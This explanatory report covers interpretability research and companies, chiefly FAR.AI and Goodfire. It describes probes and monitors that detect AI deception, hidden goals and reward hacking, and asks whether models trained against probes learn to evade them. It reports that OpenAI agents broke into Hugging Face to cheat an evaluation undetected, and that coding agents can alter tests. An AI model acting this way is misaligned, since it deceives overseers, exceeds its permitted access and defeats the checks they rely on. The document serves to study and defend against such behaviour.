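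Suppose a box has to move right along a corridor from square 1 to a target on square 7. One set of kernels detects the box and the target and starts a path at each end. Plan extension kernels then lengthen the paths, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. In this simplified version, each path grows one square at a time, and an arrow on a square means the "box right" channel is active there.

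| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | | → | |
| After one extension | → | → | | | → | → | |
| After two extensions | → | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two paths now meet, and the network has a complete plan for the box. For routes with corners, other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

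Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path from growing through them. The extension kernels also spread these negative values back along the path, so a route that runs into a dead end disappears step by step and another can take its place. Computer scientists call this backtracking and usually have to program it explicitly.

If two routes remain, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square until only the strongest is active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one right then down, the other down then right. The network chose one within two steps. When they set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

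They also used their understanding to extend the network's abilities. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable.

Taufeeque and colleagues think the network settles a debate about mesa-optimizers, AI systems that learn to pursue goals through their own internal reasoning. Evan Hubinger, later one of Apollo's early funders, and others introduced the term in 2019. The concern is that a mesa-optimizer's goals may differ from those its developers rewarded. The Sokoban network has an internal planning process, and the activations in its path channels work somewhat like estimates of a move's value. These estimates differ from the training reward in a harmless way. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, but the activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer. The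 network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

The explanation is still incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 channels, and they studied only one network closely, although they found the same main mechanisms in four others they had trained separately. The network's design also made the task easier, because each channel has the same layout as the board and people can read the plan almost like a map. Language models have no such layout. The project shows that researchers can find a learned planning process in a network's weights, but the method may not carry over to the systems FAR.AI is most concerned about.

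### Tracing behaviour back to training data

In February 2026, FAR.AI and researchers from EleutherAI and the University of Toronto applied interpretability to the more practical problem of finding which training examples give a language model an unwanted trait. This is called training-data attribution. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for every example would take far too much computation.

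Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Leaving aside its sign, the influence of a training example z is

∇Bᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L(z) is the model's prediction error on the example and B is a measure of the behaviour in question. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, with one number for each weight. The influence is therefore large when the weight changes that help the model learn the example also affect the behaviour. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, adjusts for the fact that the error is more sensitive to some weights than to others.

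Normally B is the model's error on one test answer. To find out why a model gives malicious advice, a researcher would choose one malicious answer and look for the training examples that made it more likely. But the search often finds examples that share words with the answer and have little to do with malice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the test answer with a concept. They defined

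B = v · a,

where a is the list of activations at one layer and v is the direction of the concept, taken from a probe or an SAE. The method then looks for training examples that strengthen the concept itself.

The researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly in general. They used four datasets, containing misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to maths problems, and half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had another model score how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A small part of the data often caused most of the misalignment. Training on the full set of insecure code gave an evil score of about 1 out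 of 100, while training on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high.

The results were also easier to understand. One misaligned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that happened to mention identity checks and free speech laws. The researchers used SAE features to group the training data by topic. Influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

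Concept Influence is no faster than influence functions, but Kowal and colleagues showed that two much simpler methods, which leave out the Hessian and the gradients, approximate it. Vector Filter measures only how strongly the concept is present in a training answer. Projection Difference also subtracts the concept's strength in the answer the model would have given anyway.

In the two-neuron example, the direction for law is (0.6, 0.8). Vector Filter gives a training answer with activations (5, 4) a score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. Projection Difference subtracts the score of the model's own answer. If that answer has activations (2, 0), it scores 1.2, so Projection Difference gives 6.2 − 1.2 = 5. If the model's own answer also scores 6.2 on the law direction, Projection Difference gives 0, since there is little left to learn, while Vector Filter still gives 6.2.

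The researchers timed all four methods on 1,000 training examples. The times for the two slower methods don't include calculating the inverse Hessian, which also takes a lot of computation.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | About 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 times as fast |
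| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 times as fast |

The fast methods beat influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, but were much less reliable when the two were very different. On the faulty maths solutions, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. This is a serious limitation because emergent misalignment is most surprising, and hardest to catch by reading the data, when the bad examples seem unrelated to the resulting behaviour.

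Vector Filter was still the best method on a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When trained on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked as safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. All these evil scores are low, so the experiment is better evidence of how much data a developer can leave out than of how to repair a dangerous model.

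### Probes for lies that leave no trace in the text

Apollo's probes had done no better than a language model reading the transcript, and Apollo wanted tests in which the text gave no sign of deception. FAR.AI ran such tests in 2026. Deception usually involves intent, which is hard to establish in a machine, so *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looked only for knowing falsehoods, statements that a model believes to be false.

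Some of these are easy to label because the transcript itself shows the falsehood, as when a tool reports an error and the model tells the user that everything worked. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts, mostly of this kind, in a dataset called FIBS. About three quarters came from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The answer to the added question could be true or false whether or not the original answer was honest, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting a bad first answer.

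They also used larger probes than Apollo had. The most powerful was a small neural network that combined activations from six layers and from all the tokens in the last exchange. To monitor an AI agent, they inserted a question after each action asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, then compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

The agents in these tests had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second one. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the SHADE-Arena tests, the probes reached 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions. On the BashArena tests, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The differences are small, but probes cost far less to run. The language models could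 not see the agents' written reasoning, so the results don't show that probes are better than monitors that can see it.

The hidden-goal test came closer to what Apollo had asked for. The researchers used two models that both denied having a particular goal. One had been trained to have it and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. <br>

Without the models' written reasoning, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told the lies from the honest denials. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in a similar setting.

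This is stronger evidence for white-box methods than Apollo had. But researchers deliberately trained the goal into the lying model, and a goal that emerged on its own might look different inside the network. Hollinsworth and colleagues also acknowledge that most of FIBS is artificial, that only 5.5% of its transcripts contain reasoning, and that their probes don't target statements that are true but misleading.

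In November 2026 FAR.AI released another dataset, *SynthDeception* (2026), with more realistic scenarios in which AI agents work in various fields. All of its transcripts are synthetic. FAR.AI used the dataset to train new probes and to test how well the FIBS probes work on it as models get larger. FAR.AI has separately studied whether training a model against a lie detector makes the model more honest or better at evading the detector.

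### Funding

FAR.AI could pursue several programmes at once partly because it had far more money than Apollo had at the start. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced that funders had committed more than $30 million during 2025. The main funders were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports the AI Safety Fund, and FAR.AI limits how much income it takes from AI developers.

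FAR.AI planned to use the money to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30 within a year and to start a team on technical questions in AI governance. It also planned to support at least 20 fellows a year and to hold three large alignment workshops a year instead of two.

FAR.AI did not announce a separate budget for interpretability, so the total it spends on this work is unknown. It named robustness, deception and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) as priorities for the larger research team, and mentioned interpretability only among its past achievements. Some of the money for deception research presumably pays for interpretability work on probes.

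## Goodfire as a company: founders, investors, products and customers

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that sells tools for examining the inside of AI models and changing how they behave. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024 as a public benefit corporation. Unlike Apollo and FAR.AI, which began with grants, Goodfire raised money by selling shares. By February 2026 it had raised $207 million in three rounds from investors who thought companies would pay for interpretability.

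### The founders

Ho, the chief executive, previously founded RippleMatch, a recruiting startup that uses AI. Balsam, the chief technology officer, was RippleMatch's founding engineer and led its main platform and machine learning teams while the product grew to millions of active users.

McGrath, the chief scientist, had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. McGrath also co-wrote a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them to a grandmaster. Goodfire later cited this study as the first evidence that people could learn something new by studying a model's internals, and learning from models in this way became part of its business plan.

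Goodfire worked for months from a room at South Park Commons, one of its first investors. When the founders announced their first funding, Nick Cammarata, who had left OpenAI, publicly said they were the best team to close the gap between interpretability research and its practical use. He later joined the company.

### From editing models to designing them

Goodfire first presented itself as a company that would help developers debug AI. Myra Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour. Developers usually respond to such problems by rewording the prompt, which takes a lot of trial and error, or by retraining the model, which is expensive. Goodfire proposed to edit the model's internal workings directly, which Deng compared to brain surgery. Its stated mission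 was to improve humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems, and it hoped that better control over them would reduce catastrophic risks.

By early 2026, Goodfire had a broader aim than editing finished models. In the announcement of its third round, Ho described interpretability as a way to "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it". For example, if a model keeps using legal language in ordinary letters, developers can edit it by weakening its law feature every time it runs. To design the model instead, they would find out which training examples strengthen that feature and change the training so that the model never picks up the habit.

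Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* explains this change. Developers train a model on large amounts of data and track a few overall measures of its progress, mostly without knowing what is changing inside it or why. Goodfire thinks interpretability could give them much more specific control over what a model learns. Ho had already spoken in 2025 of designing networks, but the idea now became the company's priority. This made Goodfire's work more controversial, because some safety researchers oppose using interpretability in training.

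In 2026, Goodfire still described safety as essential, but it now also promised scientific discovery. It hoped to make discoveries by studying models that had learned things about biology or materials that human experts didn't know.

### Three funding rounds

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Stated plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Hire engineers and researchers, improve the core technology |
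| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Expand research, develop the Ember platform with customers |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Build a platform for designing models, pursue scientific discovery and basic research |

The Series B valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. If that figure includes the $150 million raised in the round, the new investors received 12% of the company.

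Menlo Ventures took part in the seed round before leading the Series A, and B Capital took part in the Series A before leading the Series B. Both therefore knew the company well when they made their larger investments. But a high price also raises the value of the shares an existing investor already owns, so a valuation agreed with such an investor is weaker evidence of the company's worth than one agreed with a new investor. The Series B also included investors Goodfire had not named before, such as DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

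Goodfire's most unusual investor was Anthropic, which joined the Series A. Anthropic has a large interpretability team and had developed some of the methods Goodfire used. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Dario Amodei, who called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Goodfire also said there that it would work with developers of frontier models. Anthropic's stake could matter to other developers when they decide whether to let Goodfire examine their models.

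### Ember: finding and steering features

Goodfire's first major product, Ember, let customers use sparse autoencoders without training their own. Goodfire ran open-weight models on its own servers, along with a dictionary of labelled features for each model. A customer's program could send requests to a model over the internet, as it would to an ordinary chatbot, and could also read and change the model's features.

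A customer who wanted a model to use less legal language would first look for the relevant feature. They could search the feature labels for a phrase such as "legal language", or supply good and bad answers and have Ember find the features that differed most between them. The customer then chose a new strength for the feature, and Ember changed the model's activations accordingly while the model wrote its answer.

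This is a form of steering. A customer's program can turn a feature up or down without retraining the model. But the result depends on the dictionary. The edit will have side effects if the feature's label is wrong or if the feature also responds to something other than law. Very strong edits can also make the text incoherent.

Goodfire described Ember as model-agnostic because the same method works on many kinds of model. Each model still needs its own dictionary of features, since different models store their features in different directions. Ember also needed access to a model's activations, so it could work with a closed model only if the developer cooperated.

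Feature steering also competed with prompting. A customer can ask a model to avoid legal language, which costs almost nothing and often works. Feature steering is worth paying for mainly when a prompt fails or when the customer needs to know why the model behaves as it does.

### Silico: adjusting a model during training

In 2026 Goodfire introduced Silico, a tool that lets developers inspect and adjust models during training. Silico follows from the company's Series B announcement, which described a "model design environment" that would help customers learn what is in their models and data, improve the models' behaviour and monitor them in use. By September 2026 the product menu on Goodfire's website listed only Silico, with versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision.

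Preference training shows why developers might want such a tool. In this stage, a language model is given pairs of answers to the same question and learns to write more like the preferred answer and less like the rejected one. The preferred answers may be better overall but share an unwanted trait, which the model also learns. For example, people may prefer answers that flatter them.

A developer with access to features can look for this before training. The invented example below gives the strength of a flattery feature in each answer from four pairs.

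| Pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The average difference is 1.75, so training on these pairs would probably make the model more flattering. Removing pairs A and D, which cause the positive average, would lower it to −0.5, but the model would also lose anything useful it could have learned from them. The developer might therefore prefer to rewrite the two flattering answers. This simplified version of the approach is close to Projection Difference, one of the methods FAR.AI tested for tracing behaviour back to training data.

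Goodfire tried out this kind of work on models from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that releases its models' weights, training data and methods. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that Goodfire had predicted how preference training would change a model's behaviour and traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader improvements from training. This work required access to the preference data, which outsiders can rarely see for ordinary open-weight models.

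The amount of data makes it hard to do the same with a large model. If a layer produces 8,192 activations per token and each activation takes up 2 bytes, one token needs about 16 kilobytes. At this size, the 8 billion sets of activations that Anthropic used for its one-layer model in 2023 would take up about 131 terabytes, and a large model has dozens of layers. Goodfire has therefore had to develop infrastructure as well as interpretability methods. In February 2026 it publicly described how it collects activations from a trillion-parameter model.

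### Monitors that read activations

Goodfire also builds monitors that run probes on a model's activations while it is in use and raise an alarm when they detect a particular kind of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking*, published in September 2026, applied this approach to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding agent might change the tests instead of fixing the program. The researchers, including Matthew Kowal, who had led FAR.AI's *Concept Influence* study, reported a clear signal in the activations that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect it. In October, Goodfire released monitors that use activation probes.

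The usual alternative is to have a second language model read everything the first one writes, which takes far more computation. A linear probe on 8,192 activations needs about 8,192 multiplications for each token, while a language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, about a million times as many. In practice the difference is smaller, because a good monitor may use several layers or a more complex probe, and moving the activations around takes time. But it is still large enough for a company to check every token as the model produces it, when it might otherwise check only a sample afterwards.

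A monitor's usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms, particularly when the behaviour is rare. FAR.AI's probe for hidden goals caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Suppose a monitor had the same rates and one in 1,000 responses was a lie. Among 100,000 responses, it would catch 94 of the 100 lies but also flag 2,997 honest responses, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. No company could act on such alarms automatically, but it could have a language model check the 3,091 flagged responses, which would take about 3% of the work of checking all 100,000.

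Like Ember, these monitors need access to activations, so a company that uses a closed model has to rely on the model's developer to run the probes.

### Customers and revenue

One of Goodfire's earliest collaborators was the Arc Institute, a biology research organization in California. Arc had trained Evo 2, a model that learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text. Goodfire used its tools to look for features in Evo 2, and Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, said the tools had helped the institute extract new biological concepts from the model. Arc was therefore more interested in what Evo 2 might have learned about biology than in controlling the model.

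The Japanese internet company Rakuten wanted to detect personal information, such as names and addresses, in the messages people sent to its AI assistant. Goodfire built probes for this using SAE features. Because of privacy restrictions, it trained the probes only on artificial messages, though they had to work on real ones. This was an early commercial use of interpretability for a routine task that a company would otherwise give to another language model.

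In its Series B announcement, Goodfire also named Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital and research group, as partners. It did not explain what Microsoft used. It was working with Arc and Mayo to make new discoveries, improve their models and check that conclusions drawn from AI were scientifically sound and useful to doctors. Another partner, Prima Mente, builds AI models of biology, and Goodfire examined one of these models to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease.

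Goodfire's revenue from these relationships is unclear. It calls most of the organizations partners, and a partner may pay for a service, contribute a model to a joint study, or both. None of its three funding announcements includes a revenue figure. The $1.25 billion valuation is a poor guide to current revenue because it reflects investors' expectations of future earnings.

At the time of the Series B, Goodfire said it worked closely with a small number of organizations and was looking for a few more that wanted custom models. Such projects take a lot of researchers' time, so income from them grows only as fast as the company can hire. Income from a standard product can grow faster, and during 2026 Goodfire did more to sell one. In May it announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, an audit of data security that large companies often require of their suppliers. By September its website had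 a pricing page and offered demonstrations of Silico.

### OpenAI's interest in a purchase

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire, the agents were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. OpenAI's staff then had to work out why its models had behaved this way. Goodfire says its technology can help answer such questions.

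The technology news site The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer and that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took part in the talks. The site also reported, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, that Altman was especially interested in the work of Cammarata, who argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believe.

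The sale did not happen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarized The Information's report as saying that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, rival AI companies would have had little reason to let it examine their models, and a company Anthropic had helped fund would have belonged to Anthropic's main competitor.

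### Goodfire researchers inside OpenAI

OpenAI and Goodfire agreed on a more limited arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, lists Goodfire as one of four outside organizations whose staff will work within OpenAI to assess the safety of its models. The others are Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

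According to OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role, quoted by Mowshowitz, Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models using Goodfire's platform. They will mainly monitor training runs, find faults and help with alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers to use in making the models safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work progresses.

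OpenAI presents all four projects as independent assessments, but they are quite different. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will test specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Goodfire's project has no comparable list of claims, and its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, but he still welcomed it because OpenAI would get more help with interpretability.

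The programme as a whole also fell short of Altman's promise in September that independent evaluators would have access like that of employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because they can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

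These restrictions are a bigger problem for an organization that has to judge OpenAI's conduct than for one that studies its models. Goodfire mainly needs the models' activations and information about their training. OpenAI says it gives assessors model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training data when their work requires them. Few outside interpretability researchers have had this kind of access to a frontier lab's closed models. The public will learn the results mostly from what Goodfire publishes, and Goodfire now has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI.

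## Goodfire's research and the disputes about it

Goodfire's products depend on its research. Its researchers have searched scientific models for new knowledge, used interpretability to shape what models learn, and argued that neural networks are much easier to interpret than most of the field believes. Other researchers dispute parts of this work, especially the use of interpretability in training and the claims about individual neurons.

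### Evo 2 and the Alzheimer's study

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a Goodfire essay from early 2026, McGrath calls the company's plan to learn from scientific models "scientific abundance". The essay cites AlphaFold, a model of protein structure, as an example of a network that far exceeds human performance in a single scientific domain. Goodfire wants to build tools and AI agents to study such models. McGrath says this doesn't require building a general superintelligence.

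Goodfire's work on Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, produced one result that outsiders can compare with known biology. In 2025 Ho reported in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* that the company could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. If the model has learned how species descend from common ancestors, its activations for human DNA should be closer to those for mouse DNA than to those for yeast DNA, because humans share a more recent ancestor with mice than with yeast.

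Biologists had already worked out the tree from other evidence, so the result is a check on Goodfire's methods, not a biological discovery. Ho sees such checks as a major advantage of scientific models, because their training data comes from the physical world and researchers often know the right answer. But the check isn't very strict, because closely related species have similar DNA and simply comparing the sequences would group many of them correctly.

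Goodfire made a bolder claim in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease, and in this case there was no established answer to compare the finding with. A model can also separate patients from healthy people for reasons unrelated to the disease. For instance, if one hospital supplied most of the patients' samples and stored them differently, the model might detect the storage method. Interpretability helps because once researchers know which signal the model uses, they can measure it directly in other people, without the model. A new biomarker needs this kind of test on people whose samples weren't used to find it before doctors can rely on it.

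### Intentional design

McGrath wants developers to control what a model learns from each training example, an approach Goodfire calls intentional design. For example, training a model on many maths solutions written in the style of a pirate makes it better at maths, but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire used an SAE and the gradient, which shows how changes in the activations would affect the model's error. For each feature, the researchers measured how well its direction matched the gradient, multiplied the result by the feature's strength, and averaged over all tokens.

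The French contract from the two-neuron example shows how this works for a single token. French has the direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and law has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. Suppose training pushes the activations in the direction (1, 2). The scores are then

French: 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 2) = 2

Law: 5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2) = 11.

Training on this contract would therefore mainly affect the law feature.

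McGrath says that deleting the pirate direction from each update does not stop a model from learning pirate talk along with the maths, because the data still reward pirate talk and the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire therefore tries not to work against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights. It looks instead for methods that change what training encourages the model to learn, drawing on earlier work such as gradient routing.

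McGrath imagines that a language model could eventually monitor another model's training and use a written set of principles to decide what that model should learn from each example. Goodfire's methods can't do this yet. They mostly handle simple behaviours, and the meaning of a model's parts can drift as training changes them. But McGrath thinks intentional design would at least give interpretability researchers a clear measure of progress, because they could see whether a better understanding of a model led to better training.

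### How a probe becomes a reward

Goodfire's most detailed demonstration concerns hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning requires a reward for each attempt, and a computer can often check a maths answer automatically. A long answer about history may contain dozens of claims, and checking each one with a web search is slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to provide the reward instead. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google with 12 billion parameters, and followed these steps:

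1. They had Gemma answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the factual claims and used web searches to judge whether each was true.
2. They trained two probes on Gemma's activations to monitor its answers. One finds the factual claims, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination.
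3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to reconsider it separately from the main answer. It can keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
4. Gemini graded many of these attempts, and the researchers trained two more probes to imitate its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. During reinforcement learning, these two probes score Gemma's new attempts. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by separate scores for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma provides. Training then makes attempts with high rewards more likely.

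All four probes are more complex than a linear probe because they can give different tokens different weights. The researchers set a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Without that target, the model might have mostly learned to retract claims, which is easier than finding the right answer.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. For each flagged claim, the trained model wrote 32 possible responses and the probes helped select one. Prasad and colleagues divided the reduction into three parts:

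| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its answer makes the model more accurate in the rest of it | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with individual false claims | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

Training alone reduced hallucinations by only 10%. When the researchers left the corrections out of the answer while the model was writing it, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained Gemma achieved about the same reduction when they gave it the monitoring probes and inserted its corrections into the answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from finding doubtful claims and reminding the model to be careful.

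The system missed about 44 of every 100 hallucinations. Of the 56 or so it caught, it corrected 12, retracted 20 and handled 24 badly. About 15% of the claims it flagged were correct.

However, using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimated that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000. When the researchers selected from 256 responses, selections based on the probes were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's own ratings. Gemma's activations contained information that it didn't use well when asked for a rating. Apollo's deception probes had shown no such advantage over reading the text, but Apollo had used a different model, GPT-4o, to read it.

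Prasad and colleagues counted claims and ruled out the possibility that the model reduced its hallucinations by saying less. The trained model made an average of 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, although the average fell to 59.1 when corrections appeared in the answer. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. One weakness is that Gemini both provided the training labels and judged the final results, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

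### Does training on a probe make it less trustworthy?

If developers penalize a model whenever a probe flags deception, the model can avoid the penalty either by deceiving less or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects deception. In the second case, the model would still deceive people, but the probe would wrongly indicate that it doesn't.

McGrath accepts that simple forms of training against a probe have this problem, but says straightforward changes can prevent it. *Features as Rewards* ran the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the reward probes to the copy's activations. Since training can't change the copy, the model can't fool the probes by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads them, which is one reason the reward also includes legibility and relevance.

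After training, the researchers also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, where the probes selected good responses about as reliably as on the frozen copy. The monitoring probes, which were not used directly in the reward, still detected hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues concluded that in this case learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, but added that more training might change this.

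This is good evidence that training on a probe doesn't necessarily make it useless. But it comes from one model and one behaviour, and the researchers had an independent check. If the model had learned to fool the probes, Gemini's web searches would probably have revealed that its answers were still wrong. Developers who train a model not to deceive them may have no comparable way to find out what it intends, so a similar failure could go unnoticed.

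Another objection is that if developers use interpretability tools to shape a model, a good result from testing it with the same tools is no longer independent evidence. Amodei had proposed in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers use interpretability like a test set, which is data kept out of training so that they can measure a model's performance fairly.

McGrath calls this a real tension and suggests using different tools for training and for the final test. Training needs tools that use little enough compute to process every example, such as SAEs or parameter decomposition. The final test happens only once before release, so developers could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length. Another option is an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations.

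This would help only if the two sets of tools have different weaknesses. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful methods so far share assumptions about how models represent information. A model that learned to hide something from one of them might hide it from the others too. Goodfire calls all of its proposed solutions hypothetical and says developers would have to test them extensively before using them on a frontier model. Until then, developers have a good reason to keep their best deception detectors out of training, even if they use probes to reduce hallucinations.

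Some safety researchers also worry that interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves until they become superintelligent. McGrath says Goodfire isn't trying to do this and wants to speed up alignment methods because other companies seem to be racing towards superintelligence.

### Finding harmful examples before training

Goodfire's work with Ai2 largely avoids these problems because it uses interpretability to examine the training data, not to score the model's behaviour during training. The researchers studied Olmo 3, a language model whose preference data Ai2 had published as a dataset called Dolci. The dataset contains hundreds of thousands of pairs of preferred and rejected answers, too many for people to read.

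According to Ai2, preference training made Olmo generally more capable but also more willing to help with harmful requests. For example, it was more likely to give dangerous instructions if the user asked for them as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to training pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it.

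Their method, predictive data debugging, also found changes that nobody had thought to test for. For example, preference training had made Olmo more likely to comply with a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. This habit is harmless, but a standard safety test would not have covered it, and the same method might find a more serious one.

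Ai2 had published the model at several stages of training, so Goodfire could change one part of the process and compare the result with the official version. This comparison provides stronger evidence of cause than searching a finished model for suspicious examples. In its account of the project, Ai2 doesn't say how much Goodfire's targeted fixes improved safety or how often the predictions were wrong.

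Editing data can also cause the earlier problem. If developers keep changing a dataset until an interpretability tool stops predicting trouble, they may end up with data whose effects the tool can't detect. But the optimization pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, and people can read the examples they have changed.

### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

Cammarata's essay on neurons drew wide attention to Goodfire's research in October 2026. It challenged the main reason for using SAEs, including in Goodfire's own earlier work. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network directly, without first training a second one to untangle it.

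Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had found some of the best-known examples of superposition. When they first studied its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. In smaller networks, one neuron might respond to all cars, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If superposition were the main explanation, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated concepts together.

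Cammarata also returned to two classic examples. In the first, a neuron in the original network responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, apparently because it detected a V shape that they share. In the second, found by Cammarata and Olah in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and they had thought the network was storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination, and knows of no other published circuit that shows a network storing and recovering a feature this way.

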